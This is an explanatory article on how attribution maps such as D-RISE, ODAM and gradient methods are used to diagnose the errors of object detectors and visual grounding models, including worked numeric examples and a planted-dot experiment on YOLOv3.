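# Explaining the errors of object detection and visual grounding models

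## Detectors, grounding models and the maps used to explain them

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class label ("dog", "bicycle") and a confidence score. A visual grounding model takes an image and a text description and returns the box or boxes that match the description. Both kinds of model make mistakes, such as attaching the wrong label to a box, missing an object, boxing the wrong person in a crowd, or drawing a box where no such object exists.

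An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heatmap over the image that scores how much each part contributed to one chosen output, called the target. Researchers designed most attribution methods to explain correct outputs and tested them mainly on those, where the choice of target is rarely in doubt. When the model makes an error, the target could be either the wrong output it gave or the right output it failed to give, and the two produce different maps.

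### How a detector arrives at its boxes

A detector discards most of the boxes it considers. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a widely used detector that works in two stages. It first places a grid of reference boxes called anchors over the image, nine at each position (three sizes in three shapes), or roughly 20,000 for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. A small network gives each anchor an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether it holds any object, and shifts its edges to fit. Many of the resulting boxes nearly coincide, so a procedure called non-maximum suppression goes through them from the highest score down and deletes every box that overlaps too much with a better-scoring one. This leaves about 2,000 boxes. At test time, the top 300 are enough for the second stage, which assigns a class to each box and adjusts its edges again.

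One-stage detectors skip the proposal step. The first model in the best-known family, *YOLO*, divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts several boxes. *You Only Look Once* (2015) defines a box's confidence as the probability that it contains an object multiplied by its expected overlap with the true box. The model then multiplies that confidence by the cell's class probabilities. A box with confidence 0.8 in a cell that gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 gets a "dog" score of 0.48.

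Most detectors then apply a confidence threshold to remove low-scoring boxes and non-maximum suppression, class by class, to remove duplicates. Some recent detectors do without the suppression step. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, train a branch of the network to give a single box per object, and detectors derived from the transformer model DETR also return a set of boxes directly. Most detectors built on convolutional networks still need suppression.

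The pruning matters for explaining errors because it discards candidates that the model had scored. With a threshold of 0.3, an object whose best box scored 0.29 is missing from the output, just like an object for which the model had no box. Methods that try to explain a missed object usually work with these discarded candidates.

### Measuring overlap

The standard measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the shift is 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33.

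A box usually counts as accurate at 0.5 or above, a fairly lenient threshold that these two squares reach at a shift of about 33 pixels. COCO, the most common detection benchmark, consists of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Its main accuracy figure is an average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

### Adding text: Grounding DINO and Florence-2

An ordinary detector has a fixed list of classes. Grounding DINO takes its classes from a text prompt. As Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Grounding DINO*, one network turns the image into more than 10,000 feature vectors, and another turns the text into at most 256, one for each word or piece of a word. The model mixes the two at three points:

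- Early layers let image features draw on text features and the reverse.
- A selection step keeps the 900 image features that best match some part of the text, as starting points for boxes.
- The decoder, which refines those 900 into boxes, consults both image and text at every layer.

The model then scores each finished box against each piece of the text and uses these scores as confidences. For detection, the prompt is the class names joined together. For referring expression comprehension, where one description picks out one object, the model returns the box with the highest score, even if the description fits nothing in the image.

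Visual grounding models often choose the wrong object. RefCOCO is a dataset of short descriptions of objects in COCO photographs. On its validation set, the small version of Grounding DINO chose the right object 50.4% of the time without training on such data, and 89.2% after fine-tuning on it. Liu and colleagues also report that the model sometimes produces false positives, which they call hallucination.

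Florence-2 (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead writes its boxes as text. Its vocabulary includes location tokens, with 1,000 bins for the coordinates, and a sequence of four tokens gives a box's top-left and bottom-right corners. The model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction and has no component dedicated to detection.

This makes Florence-2 flexible but harder to probe, since it returns no confidence score for a box and no list of rejected candidates. In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) therefore had to use IoU alone to measure how hiding parts of an image affected Florence-2's boxes. With Grounding DINO, they could also measure gradual drops in confidence.

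### Kinds of error

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sorted detection errors by two IoU thresholds, 0.5 for a box that is on the object and 0.1 for one that is on the background. Their scheme also has categories for duplicate boxes and for boxes that are both misplaced and mislabelled, which matter less here. With grounding included, the main kinds are these:

- Misclassification: the box overlaps an object with an IoU of at least 0.5, but the label is wrong.
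- Poor localization: the label is right, but the IoU lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Missed detection: an object is in the image, and the model returns no sufficiently accurate and confident box for it.
- Wrong object grounded: the model boxes something other than what the text describes. In practice the test is an IoU below 0.5 with the correct box.
- Hallucinated output: the model returns a box, label or word for something that is not in the image. For detectors, Bolya and colleagues count a box as a background error if its IoU with every annotated object is at most 0.1.

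Definitions of error categories differ slightly between studies, so published figures for "missed" objects do not always measure the same thing. Bolya and colleagues separate poor localization from missed objects, whereas Chen and colleagues count an object as undetected if the IoU is below 0.5 or the confidence is low, which groups a badly placed box with no box at all.

These names describe outputs, and the same output can have several causes. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced each object missed by two detectors to the component that lost it. They counted an object as missed if no final box had both the right class and an IoU above 0.5. On COCO, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of 36,335 objects, and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, missed 32.7%.

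| What went wrong inside the detector | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| A good candidate existed, but the adjustment of its edges spoiled it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| A well-placed box existed, but the classifier scored it as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| A well-placed box existed, but only a wrong class scored above the threshold | 12.2% | 9.5% |
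| A correct box existed, but a worse box with a higher score suppressed it | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The type of an error does not always show which part of the model caused it. Miller and colleagues found that most of the missed objects categorized as poor localization traced back to the classifier, not to the part of the network that places boxes. In one of their examples, the detector produced a well-placed box, but non-maximum suppression removed it in favor of a badly placed one with a higher score. An attribution map does not identify the responsible component either, because it scores regions of the image, not parts of the model.

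### Three ways to make a map

Gradient methods start from one number in the model's output, such as the score for "dog" in a particular box, and work backwards through the network to calculate how small changes in the pixels, or in an intermediate layer, would change it. They are fast, but they need access to the model's internals. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) argues that they can't be used for missed objects, because there is no detection to start from. That seems too strong, since a rejected candidate still has a score. Chen and colleagues later computed gradient maps for undetected objects, although the maps performed poorly. Another concern with Grounding DINO is that the gradient reflects the text as well as the image, because the model has mixed the two.

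Random masking requires no access to the model's internals. The method hides random parts of the image thousands of times, runs the detector on each version and records how closely the best box it returns matches a target box and label. Regions that tend to be visible when the match is good get high scores. The target can be any box and label, including one the model did not return for the original image. The method is slow, and its scores are somewhat noisy because each is an average over random masks.

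Region search also needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but it selects which parts of the image to show the model. It first cuts the image into patches that follow visible edges (about 100 in the experiments of Chen and colleagues). It then adds the patches one at a time, each time taking the one that most improves a score for the target. The map ranks the patches by the order in which they were added. This method tends to find small sets of regions that are enough to produce the target. However, the order can depend on how the image was cut up, and a patch that mixes helpful and harmful content gets a single score.

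All three show where in the image the target's score is sensitive to change, but not why the model learned that sensitivity. For example, when Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps for "sink" over many detections, the area above the sink, outside the box, scored high. The map showed them where to look, but they needed the training data to explain the result. They realized that annotators had not counted the faucet as part of the sink, and that in most images a faucet sits just above the sink. The model had evidently learned to use the faucet.

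When a method blacks out most of a photograph, the result is unlike the images in the training set, so some of the change in score may come from the blacking out itself rather than from the loss of what was hidden.

### Testing a map

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. A map can look convincing to a person without being faithful. The two common tests of faithfulness use the map to rank the parts of the image by importance. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the parts from most to least important, while the deletion test starts from the full image and removes them in the same order. Both tests measure the target's score after each step. For detectors, this score usually combines the confidence in the target class with the IoU between the predicted and target boxes. The area under the curve of these scores is the insertion or deletion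 score.

Here is an invented example with five points, for a correct detection that scores 0.7 on the full image.

| Share of the image revealed or removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's score, insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Target's score, deletion | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The area is calculated by averaging each pair of neighbouring scores, multiplying by the step width, and adding the results. For insertion this gives 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.75 + 0.7) = 0.61, and for deletion 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.16. A good map ranks the decisive parts first, so a higher area is better for insertion, where adding those parts raises the score early, and a lower area is better for deletion, where removing them should make the score drop sharply.

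Suppose instead that the model missed the object, and the target is the correct box and label. That target scores only 0.1 on the full image, and the insertion curve might run 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1. The score rises as the helpful parts are added and falls as the rest of the image returns. The area is 0.29, less than half of the earlier figure, though the ranking may be just as good. We can therefore use insertion scores to compare two methods on the same samples, but not to show that a method explains errors less well than successes.

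Deletion is even less useful in this case. The target's score starts at 0.1 and can hardly fall, so nearly any map gets a low deletion score. This may be why Chen and colleagues report only insertion scores, not deletion scores, for failed samples.

Location metrics instead compare the map with the annotated object. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest point falls on the object. A variant, the energy pointing game, measures the share of the map's total weight that falls inside the object's box. Both are easy to compute, but they assume that the model's output depended on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that this assumption can be false even for a correct detection. If the model relies on context, as with the faucet, a faithful map should highlight the context, but it will score lower on these metrics as a result.

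The assumption that a good map highlights the object is much weaker for errors. A wrong label may well come from the object's surroundings, in which case a map that highlights only the object is suspect. A hallucinated box has no corresponding object to highlight. Chen and colleagues gave the same reason for computing their location metrics only on samples that the model had detected correctly. The restriction is sensible, but it means that high location scores provide no evidence about how well a method's maps explain errors.

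### Why this output, and why not the right one

Suppose a detector draws a box around a bus and labels it "truck". To explain why the model returned "truck", we use the predicted target, which is the model's own box and label, and map which parts of the image support "truck". To explain why it did not return "bus", we use the true target, which is the annotated box with the label "bus", and map which parts support or count against the right answer. The two maps may overlap heavily, since buses and trucks both have wheels and windows, or they may differ in a way that suggests why the model confused the two.

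Asking why the model gave its output requires only that output, so anyone running a detector on unlabelled footage can do it, even without knowing that the output is wrong. Asking why the model did not give the right answer requires knowing the right answer, either from an annotation or from someone who has looked at the image. Petsiuk and colleagues computed a map for each question when labels were wrong or boxes were badly placed, and examined the difference between the two maps. Chen and colleagues always used the correct box and label as the target, so their maps of failures concern the answer the model should have given.

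Nor are both targets available for every error.

| Error | Predicted target | True target |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | The box with the wrong label | The annotated box with the right label |
| Poor localization | The misplaced box | The annotated box |
| Missed detection | None | The annotated box and label |
| Wrong object grounded | The box on the wrong object | The box on the object described |
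| Hallucinated output | The box, label or word returned | None |

When a model misses an object, it produces no box to explain. The explanation has to start from the true target, so it always depends on someone knowing what was there. When a model hallucinates an object, the right answer was to return nothing, and "nothing" has no box or label whose score a method could track while it hides parts of the image. A map can still show what supported the false box, but it is much harder to show with this kind of method what should have stopped the model from drawing it.

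## Random masking: a missed backpack, a television called a microwave and a planted blue dot

Explaining why a model missed an object requires a method that accepts a target the model never returned. D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2020, accepts such targets. It extends RISE, a random-masking method for image classifiers (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Several later methods outperform D-RISE, but its paper was an early attempt to apply attribution maps to missed objects, wrong labels and badly placed boxes. Later papers have reused both the method and its way of interpreting errors.

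### How D-RISE makes a map

The inputs are an image, a detector and a target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, and switch each cell on or off at random with equal probability. Stretch the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, which softens the edges between cells, and crop it at a random offset. The result is a mask M, with values from 0 (the pixel turns black) to 1 (the pixel stays as it was).
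2. Multiply the image by the mask and run the detector on the result.
3. Compare every candidate box with the target, and keep the highest similarity as the mask's weight w.
4. Repeat this for N masks, usually 5,000, and add up the masks, each multiplied by its weight.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko explain that the masks hide blocks because hiding scattered single pixels can make a model's score jump erratically and would allow far too many possible masks to sample well.

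The similarity between a target t and a candidate j is a product of three factors:

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

P is the list of class probabilities, and O is the candidate's objectness score. When someone specifies the target by hand, its P is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. The cosine is then the candidate's probability for that class, divided by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. Faster R-CNN gives no objectness score with its final boxes, so O is left out. Because the factors are multiplied, a candidate that has a low value for any one of them gets a low similarity.

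Suppose the target is a box around a backpack with the label "backpack", and the detector produces two candidate detections near that box for one masked image. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU with the target | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability of "backpack" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "handbag" | 0.3 | 0 |
| Probability of "person" | 0.1 | 0.7 |
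| Objectness | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cosine | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Similarity | 0.31 | 0.22 |

For candidate A, the cosine is 0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.88, and the similarity is 0.7 × 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.31. Candidate B fits the target box better, but its similarity is lower because it is mostly a "person" box. The mask's weight is the higher of the two similarities, 0.31.

The finished map is H = Σ wᵢMᵢ, summed over all the masks.

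With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-center graphics card. Mapping both the wrong answer and the right one takes almost no extra computation, because every target in an image uses the same detector runs and only the comparison in step 3 changes. When Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the detector's trained weights with random ones, the maps became unintelligible. This is a basic check that the maps depend on what the model has learned, and some older attribution methods fail it.

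### The missed backpack

When the detector missed a backpack in one photograph, Petsiuk and colleagues used the annotated box and label as the target, and the map highlighted the backpack's straps. They inferred that the detector still used the straps as evidence for a backpack, and that the failure probably happened later, for example in non-maximum suppression. They suggested that if a map highlights no relevant region, the model may never have learned the necessary features.

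Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, interpret a similar map differently. Their method, D-CLOSE, replaces the square grid of D-RISE with patches that follow visible edges, at five scales. The detector YOLOX had missed a bench, and the map again highlighted parts of it. They suggested that the features may have been too weak to affect the final decision. If so, the detector had too little evidence, and nothing went wrong after it found the features. Neither group looked inside the detector to check its explanation.

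Miller and colleagues did look inside the models, though they studied different detectors and images. On COCO, they found far more misses where the classifier scored a well-placed box as background than where a correct box was suppressed. Suppression is the example that Petsiuk and colleagues give. In the background cases, the first stage of Faster R-CNN had correctly marked the region as likely to contain an object.

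Suppose that in such a case the best box has a "backpack" probability of 0.2, below the detector's threshold. Its similarity to the target will still rise when the straps are visible and fall when they are hidden, so D-RISE will highlight the straps. It would also highlight them if the detector had produced a good box and then suppressed it, or if "handbag" had narrowly beaten "backpack". The map is therefore little help in identifying which component failed. If the COCO figures carry over, weak evidence is a better first guess than suppression.

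The map also doesn't directly show how the model handled the full photograph, because it averages over masked images that each hide about half of it. Hiding the person who wears the backpack may produce a "backpack" candidate that does not exist for the full photograph. Highlighted straps therefore show that the straps can support the right answer when other things are hidden, but not that they did so in the original image.

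An empty map is even harder to interpret, for several reasons:

- The result depends on which candidates enter the comparison. Chen and colleagues describe the original D-RISE as considering only high-confidence boxes, whereas its own paper describes the candidates as proposals, before any thresholding. If a threshold applies, an object whose candidates all score 0.2 can produce an empty map even though the detector responded to it. When Chen and colleagues used D-RISE for comparison, they let it use low-confidence boxes too.
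- Some objects may be recognizable only when nearly all of them is visible. An object that covers 16 grid cells is fully visible in about one mask in 65,000, so 5,000 masks will probably never show it whole.
- The detector may have learned the features of backpacks in general but fail to find them in this photograph, because the backpack is dark, partly hidden or seen from an odd angle.

Miller and colleagues tested both detectors on books, bottles and cups that a person rotated in front of a robot. Most of the misses came from the classifier scoring a wrong class above the right one, which was a much less common cause on COCO. They suspected that the training images lacked those viewpoints. "Never learned" may be a fair description of such a gap, but a map of one image can't establish it. We would have to run the detector on other images of the same kind of object.

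### Subtracting one map from another

For wrong labels and badly placed boxes, Petsiuk and colleagues subtracted the map for the true target from the map for the predicted target:

H(predicted) − H(true) = Σ (wᵢ(predicted) − wᵢ(true)) Mᵢ

The difference is positive where showing a region helped the wrong answer more than the right one, and negative where it helped the right answer more. It is zero where showing the region helped both equally, which makes the difference useful when the two maps overlap heavily.

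In one example, the detector's box around an umbrella extended too far. The difference map was high on the handle, and Petsiuk and colleagues concluded that the handle had caused the extension. That seems plausible and is easy to test. If they are right, painting over the handle should make the box shrink.

In another, the detector labelled a television "microwave". The paper gives two explanations of the same maps. The main text attributes the mistake to the context around the television, but the caption attributes it to the model confusing the television's panel with that of a microwave. More training images of televisions in kitchens might help with the first problem but not the second. Covering the panel in one copy of the image and the surroundings in another might have shown which explanation is right, but the paper reports no such test.

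Truong and colleagues repeated the approach with YOLOX. The detector had labelled a bed "couch", and they concluded that it relied too much on the surroundings. It had also drawn a poor box around a dining table. Judging by the maps, it had used the tabletop and ignored the legs. These are again interpretations of single images, and no edited image confirms them.

The result of a subtraction also depends on the scale of the two maps. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 for "microwave" and 0.1 for "television". If we subtract the raw maps, the result is nearly the same as the "microwave" map, because the "television" values are so small. If we first rescale both maps to the same range, noise in the "television" map counts as much as the real pattern in the "microwave" map. Neither choice is obviously correct, so the colors in a difference map are hard to interpret unless we know which was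 used.

### The planted dot

Nobody knows for certain why the detector labelled the television "microwave". For a stricter test, Petsiuk and colleagues built a fault into a detector. In every COCO image with a fire hydrant, they placed a blue dot at the top-left corner of the hydrant's box. In every image with a stop sign, they placed a yellow dot at the top-right corner of the sign's box. They trained YOLOv3 on the altered images for 50 epochs (passes through the data).

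On test images without dots, average precision was 10.96% lower for fire hydrants and 12.69% lower for stop signs, in relative terms. It was no lower for the other classes. The detector had therefore come to rely partly on the dots, but it could still find most of these objects without them.

The next step was to move the dots around in test images and map the errors that followed.

| Position of the dot | What the detector did | What the map highlighted |
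|---|---|---|
| Blue dot well away from a hydrant | Drew a "fire hydrant" box on the background | The dot |
| Blue dot well away from a hydrant | Labelled the hydrant "bottle" | The top of the hydrant or the dot (the paper gives both) |
| Yellow dot in an image with a stop sign and a blue sign below it | Found the stop sign, but also labelled the blue sign "stop sign" | The dot for the false sign, but not for the real one |

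The blue dots affected the placement of boxes as well as the labels. Moving the dot from the corner of a hydrant's box to the inside made the predicted box narrower. When Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps for all detected hydrants, a bright spot appeared in the top-left corner, which could have alerted a developer to the problem before anyone examined individual errors.

The false hydrant is much better evidence than the backpack or the television, because there was independent reason to believe the map when it highlighted the dot. The experimenters had created the association between dots and hydrants, the drop in precision confirmed it without using any map, and moving the dot changed the output. The map for the correctly detected stop sign in the same image did not highlight the dot, so D-RISE does not simply highlight any conspicuous dot.

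The cause of the hydrant being labelled "bottle" is less clear. The main text attributes the error to the top of the hydrant, which looks like a bottle top, while the caption cites the maps as evidence that the blue dot caused both errors. Both explanations may be incomplete. The detector had learned to associate hydrants with a dot at the corner of the box, and this hydrant had none there. If the missing dot weakened the evidence for "fire hydrant" enough for "bottle" to score higher, a map could not show that cause, because it can only highlight things that are in the image. So even with a planted fault, we know what was wrong with the detector in general but not always what caused a particular error.

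The experiment has other limits. Petsiuk and colleagues show selected images and don't report how often the map of an error pointed to the dot, so we cannot calculate a success rate. A compact, brightly colored dot in a fixed position is also an easy cause to find with random masks. A detector that relies on a subtle texture or on the general look of a street might be harder to diagnose. Moving the dots sometimes made the detector miss objects as well, but the published examples do not include a map of such a miss. (Other experiments with planted faults, including tests of whether people can find them, come up later.)

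The same paper includes a study of user trust, which did not examine errors. The study used 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and a smaller, less accurate version had detected correctly, so that people could not judge the models by their detections. Thirty-two online workers compared the two models' maps. They preferred YOLOv3's map in 50.2% of responses and the smaller model's in 27.4%.

### Why weak targets produce noisy maps

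Random masking works less well when the target hardly responds to the masks, which is common for missed objects. To see why, write each weight as the average weight w̄ plus a deviation dᵢ. For simplicity, treat each mask as either showing or hiding a pixel completely. The value of the map at pixel x is then

H(x) = w̄ × (number of masks that show x) + Σ dᵢMᵢ(x)

The first part reflects only how often the random masks happened to show each pixel, so it contains no information about where the evidence is. Any real pattern is in the second part.

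With 5,000 masks, each pixel is visible in about 2,500 of them, with a standard deviation of 35 (√(5,000 × 0.5 × 0.5)). If the target's similarity is the same for every mask, the map is almost uniform, with pixels typically differing from the average by 1.4%. But maps are normally displayed with the lowest value at one end of the color scale and the highest at the other. Over the 256 cells of a 16 by 16 grid, the counts will run from about 2,400 to 2,600, and rescaling stretches this range over all the colors. The picture then has bright and dark patches even though no region affects the similarity.

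An invented example shows how a real signal can disappear. Suppose one grid cell contains the decisive evidence.

| | Correct detection | Missed object |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight when the cell is visible | 0.8 | 0.052 |
| Average weight when it is hidden | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| Map value at the decisive cell | 2,000 | 130 |
| Average map value elsewhere | 1,250 | 125 |
| Typical chance variation between cells | 23 | 1.8 |

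For the correct detection, the decisive cell stands out by 750, over 30 times the chance variation. For the missed object, it stands out by 5, less than three times the chance variation. With 256 cells, the highest one would stand out by about that much through chance alone.

Low similarities are a problem only when the weights are also nearly constant across masks. Weights of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same map after rescaling as weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Nearly constant weights are likely for a missed object if neighboring boxes overlap the target a little and give its class a small probability under almost any mask.

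A simple way to correct this noise is to divide each pixel's total by the number of masks that showed it. Truong and colleagues do this in D-CLOSE. In their tests, adding this step on its own raised the gap between insertion and deletion scores only from 87.31 to 87.35 percentage points. We would expect a small effect for ordinary detections, where the real pattern is much larger than the noise. The effect should be larger for missed objects, but they did not measure it there.

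Correcting for the counts does not help if only a few masks produce a match. Suppose that 5 of the 5,000 masks reveal the missed object well enough for a good candidate to appear, and the rest give a similarity of zero. The map is then the sum of five random masks. Any given cell has a 1 in 32 chance of being visible in all five, so about 8 of the 256 cells will reach the maximum by luck. The only solutions are to use many more masks or to choose them less randomly.

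Noise can be a problem even for strong targets. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, always targeting the class with the highest score. Each run used 32,768 masks, about four times as many as the original RISE experiments had used for the same classifier. The three maps agreed for only 389 photographs, though the exact number means little because it depends on the cutoff the researchers chose for agreement. Changing the color that replaced the hidden parts also changed some maps considerably.

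The backpack's map was especially prone to noise. Petsiuk and colleagues made it with a finer grid, 30 by 30, and note that such maps have more "speckles" because a finer grid needs more masks. Still, chance is unlikely to produce bright areas that follow a backpack's straps, so the pattern is probably real. An irregular patch beside a missed object would be much less trustworthy. An easy check is to compute the map again with new random masks and see whether the patch stays in the same place.

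### Later comparisons

Researchers still use D-RISE, mostly as a baseline. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, criticized D-RISE for its noisy backgrounds and its dependence on grid cell size. A 16 by 16 grid worked better for a baseball bat than for the much larger person holding it. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about three minutes per image on their detector, while their gradient method took about 2 milliseconds per prediction.

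Speed is not everything, however. On Grounding DINO, Chen and colleagues found that D-RISE had better insertion scores than ODAM and every other older method they tried, though their own region search did better still. *PhaseWin* (2026) describes a faster version of that search and compares it with the same baselines. These are the results for objects in COCO that Grounding DINO detected correctly:

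| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Model runs per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (gradients) | 0.244 | 0.153 | not reported |
| ODAM (gradients) | 0.310 | 0.052 | not reported |
| D-RISE (random masks) | 0.441 | 0.040 | 5,000 |
| Region search, 100 patches | 0.546 | 0.038 | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin, 50 patches | 0.479 | 0.042 | 537 |

PhaseWin scores higher than D-RISE on insertion with about a ninth of the model runs, though D-RISE does slightly better on deletion. On Grounding DINO's errors, D-RISE is again the best of the older methods, but it scores below region search by a wider relative margin. *PhaseWin* attributes similar gaps for misclassified photographs to weak target responses, which make estimates from random masks less reliable.

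*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, October 2026) applied D-RISE to 600 pedestrians in driving footage. D-RISE scored 0.112 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.350 for EigenCAM, a fast method that summarizes the detector's internal activations without using a target. But the deletion scores mostly followed the strength of the detection, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82, so weakly detected pedestrians seemed to have the best explanations because their detection scores started lower. Dividing by the initial score did not fully solve this, because the ratio became unstable when that score was close to zero. The test covered only pedestrians that the detector had found, although the ones it missed matter more for road safety.

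## Gradient maps: a dog detected as a cat

A gradient map takes only one forward and one backward pass through the detector, so a developer could map every error in a test set. Several papers have used such maps to propose plausible causes for individual errors, but they rarely test whether those causes are right.

### From one output number to a map

A gradient could start from any of several numbers in a detection. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) presents a software toolkit, the Detector Explanation Toolkit, that makes five maps for each detection: one for the score of the chosen class and one for each of the four box coordinates. We would look at the class map to explain a wrong label, and at the map for the right edge to explain a box that extends too far to the right.

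The next choice is how far back through the network to trace the gradient. Tracing it to the pixels gives a detailed but noisy map, while stopping at an intermediate layer gives a coarser and smoother one. Such a layer consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers called activations, which are high where a certain pattern occurs in the image.

*Grad-CAM* (2017) was designed for networks that label or caption whole images. It uses the last convolutional layer, where it averages the gradient over each channel's grid, multiplies the channel by that average, and adds up the channels. Because each channel has one weight for the whole image, a map for one person's box tends to highlight everyone in the picture.

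ODAM (Object Detector Activation Maps), the method of Zhao and Chan, keeps a separate weight for every position:

H = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ) ∘ Aₖ )

Y is the chosen output number, Aₖ is the grid of activations in channel k, and ∂Y/∂Aₖ is the grid of gradients. Φ blurs the gradients slightly to reduce noise, ∘ multiplies the two grids position by position, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero.

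Suppose a photograph shows two people, and we want to explain the box around the one on the left. To keep the invented numbers simple, we skip the blurring and assume the layer has only two positions and one channel, which responds to people.

| | Left person | Right person |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient of the left box's score | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: weight | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM: map | 1 | 1 |
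| ODAM: weight | 0.4 | 0 |
| ODAM: map | 2 | 0 |

Zhao and Chan tested this difference on photographs of crowds. They showed people a map and asked them to draw a box around the person they thought the detector had found. The answers were right for 94% of ODAM's maps, 61% of D-RISE's and 14% of Grad-CAM's.

The ReLU removes whatever counted against the output, so if a dog's snout lowered the "cat" score, a map of that score will not show it. For box edges, the ReLU's effect depends on how the detector encodes them. FCOS, the one-stage detector that Zhao and Chan mostly used, predicts how far each edge lies from a central point, so the standard map shows what pushed the edge outward. This helps explain why a box is too large. If the box is too small, reversing the sign of the gradient would show what pulled the edge inward.

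The second is whether to start from the raw class score or from the probability that the model calculates from it. Padmanabhan and colleagues use the raw score. If fur raises the raw scores for "cat" and "dog" equally, a map for "cat" will highlight the fur, although the fur does nothing to favor one over the other. Now suppose that the model converts the scores with a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all classes add up to 1, and that only these two classes have a real chance. The gradient of the "cat" probability is then

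p(cat) × p(dog) × (gradient of "cat" score − gradient of "dog" score)

and the fur cancels out. Many one-stage detectors score each class independently, so for them even the probability map would include the fur.

### The imagined tail

Padmanabhan and colleagues applied their toolkit to a photograph in which EfficientDet-D0, a one-stage detector, had labelled a dog "cat". They made one map with guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network and tends to produce crisp outlines. They made a second with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the image changes gradually from blank to the photograph, and they averaged this map over several slightly noisy copies of the photograph.

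Both maps highlighted parts of the dog and a striped pattern in the background along the edge of its body. In the first map, the researchers also saw the outline of a tail. They concluded that the model was "imagining a long tail" and therefore chose "cat". They displayed the map without the photograph underneath to make the tail easier to see.

This may be right, but the map shows only that the "cat" score was sensitive to those areas. The researchers interpreted a shape as a tail. A simpler explanation, that this dog's face or coat looks like a cat's, would also fit, since the maps highlight parts of the dog. Guided backpropagation also tends to draw outlines, so a line along a striped edge is not very surprising.

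Several further results would turn the interpretation into a finding:

- The stripes affect the label. If we replace them with a plain background and run the detector again, the "cat" score should fall relative to the "dog" score. Painting over an equally large area elsewhere should have much less effect.
- The resemblance to a tail matters. Moving the stripes away from the dog, or breaking them up, should have nearly the same effect as removing them. If the detector still returns "cat", the stripes may matter as texture.
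- The detector treats long tails as evidence for cats. Hiding the tails of correctly detected cats should lower their scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that long tails are predominant among the cats in COCO, but they give no count, and many dogs have long tails too.
- The effect is repeatable. Adding similar stripes beside other dogs should raise their "cat" scores.

Neither the main text nor the appendix reports such a test, although the toolkit already has a function that deletes the highest-ranked pixels and runs the detector again. In a demonstration with another detector, deleting 80% of the most important pixels left no detections. We could not learn much about the stripes from a deletion that large, but we could from a smaller, targeted edit. The paper also reports deletion and insertion scores, but not separately for errors.

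The appendix contains more errors that the researchers explained in the same way. In one, EfficientDet-D0 drew a box around a cat but left out its tail, and the map for the box's bottom edge highlighted the end of the tail. The researchers concluded that the detector had looked at the tail but missed it because of nearby features of a computer monitor. However, the same map would have seemed an equally good explanation if the box had included the tail.

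In another case, a single box covered several chairs, and the edge maps highlighted all of them. The researchers concluded that the detector was treating the chairs as one object, which is plausible but was already clear from the box.

### A surfboard, a bed and a motorcycle

Zhao and Chan also used ODAM to examine errors. They compared maps of right and wrong predictions, which is more informative than looking only at maps of wrong ones. But they based each proposed cause on the maps alone and did not edit any image to check it.

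| Error | Proposed cause, as seen in the map | An edit that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A surfboard's box extends too far to the right | A person's leg | Paint over the leg |
| Another surfboard's box does the same | The sea horizon | Blur or move the horizon |
| A bed also gets a "bench" box | The long metal frame at the end of the bed | Cover the frame with bedding |
| A person fixing a wheel gets a "motorcycle" box | Features of two motorcycles parked nearby | Remove the motorcycles in one copy and the wheel in another |

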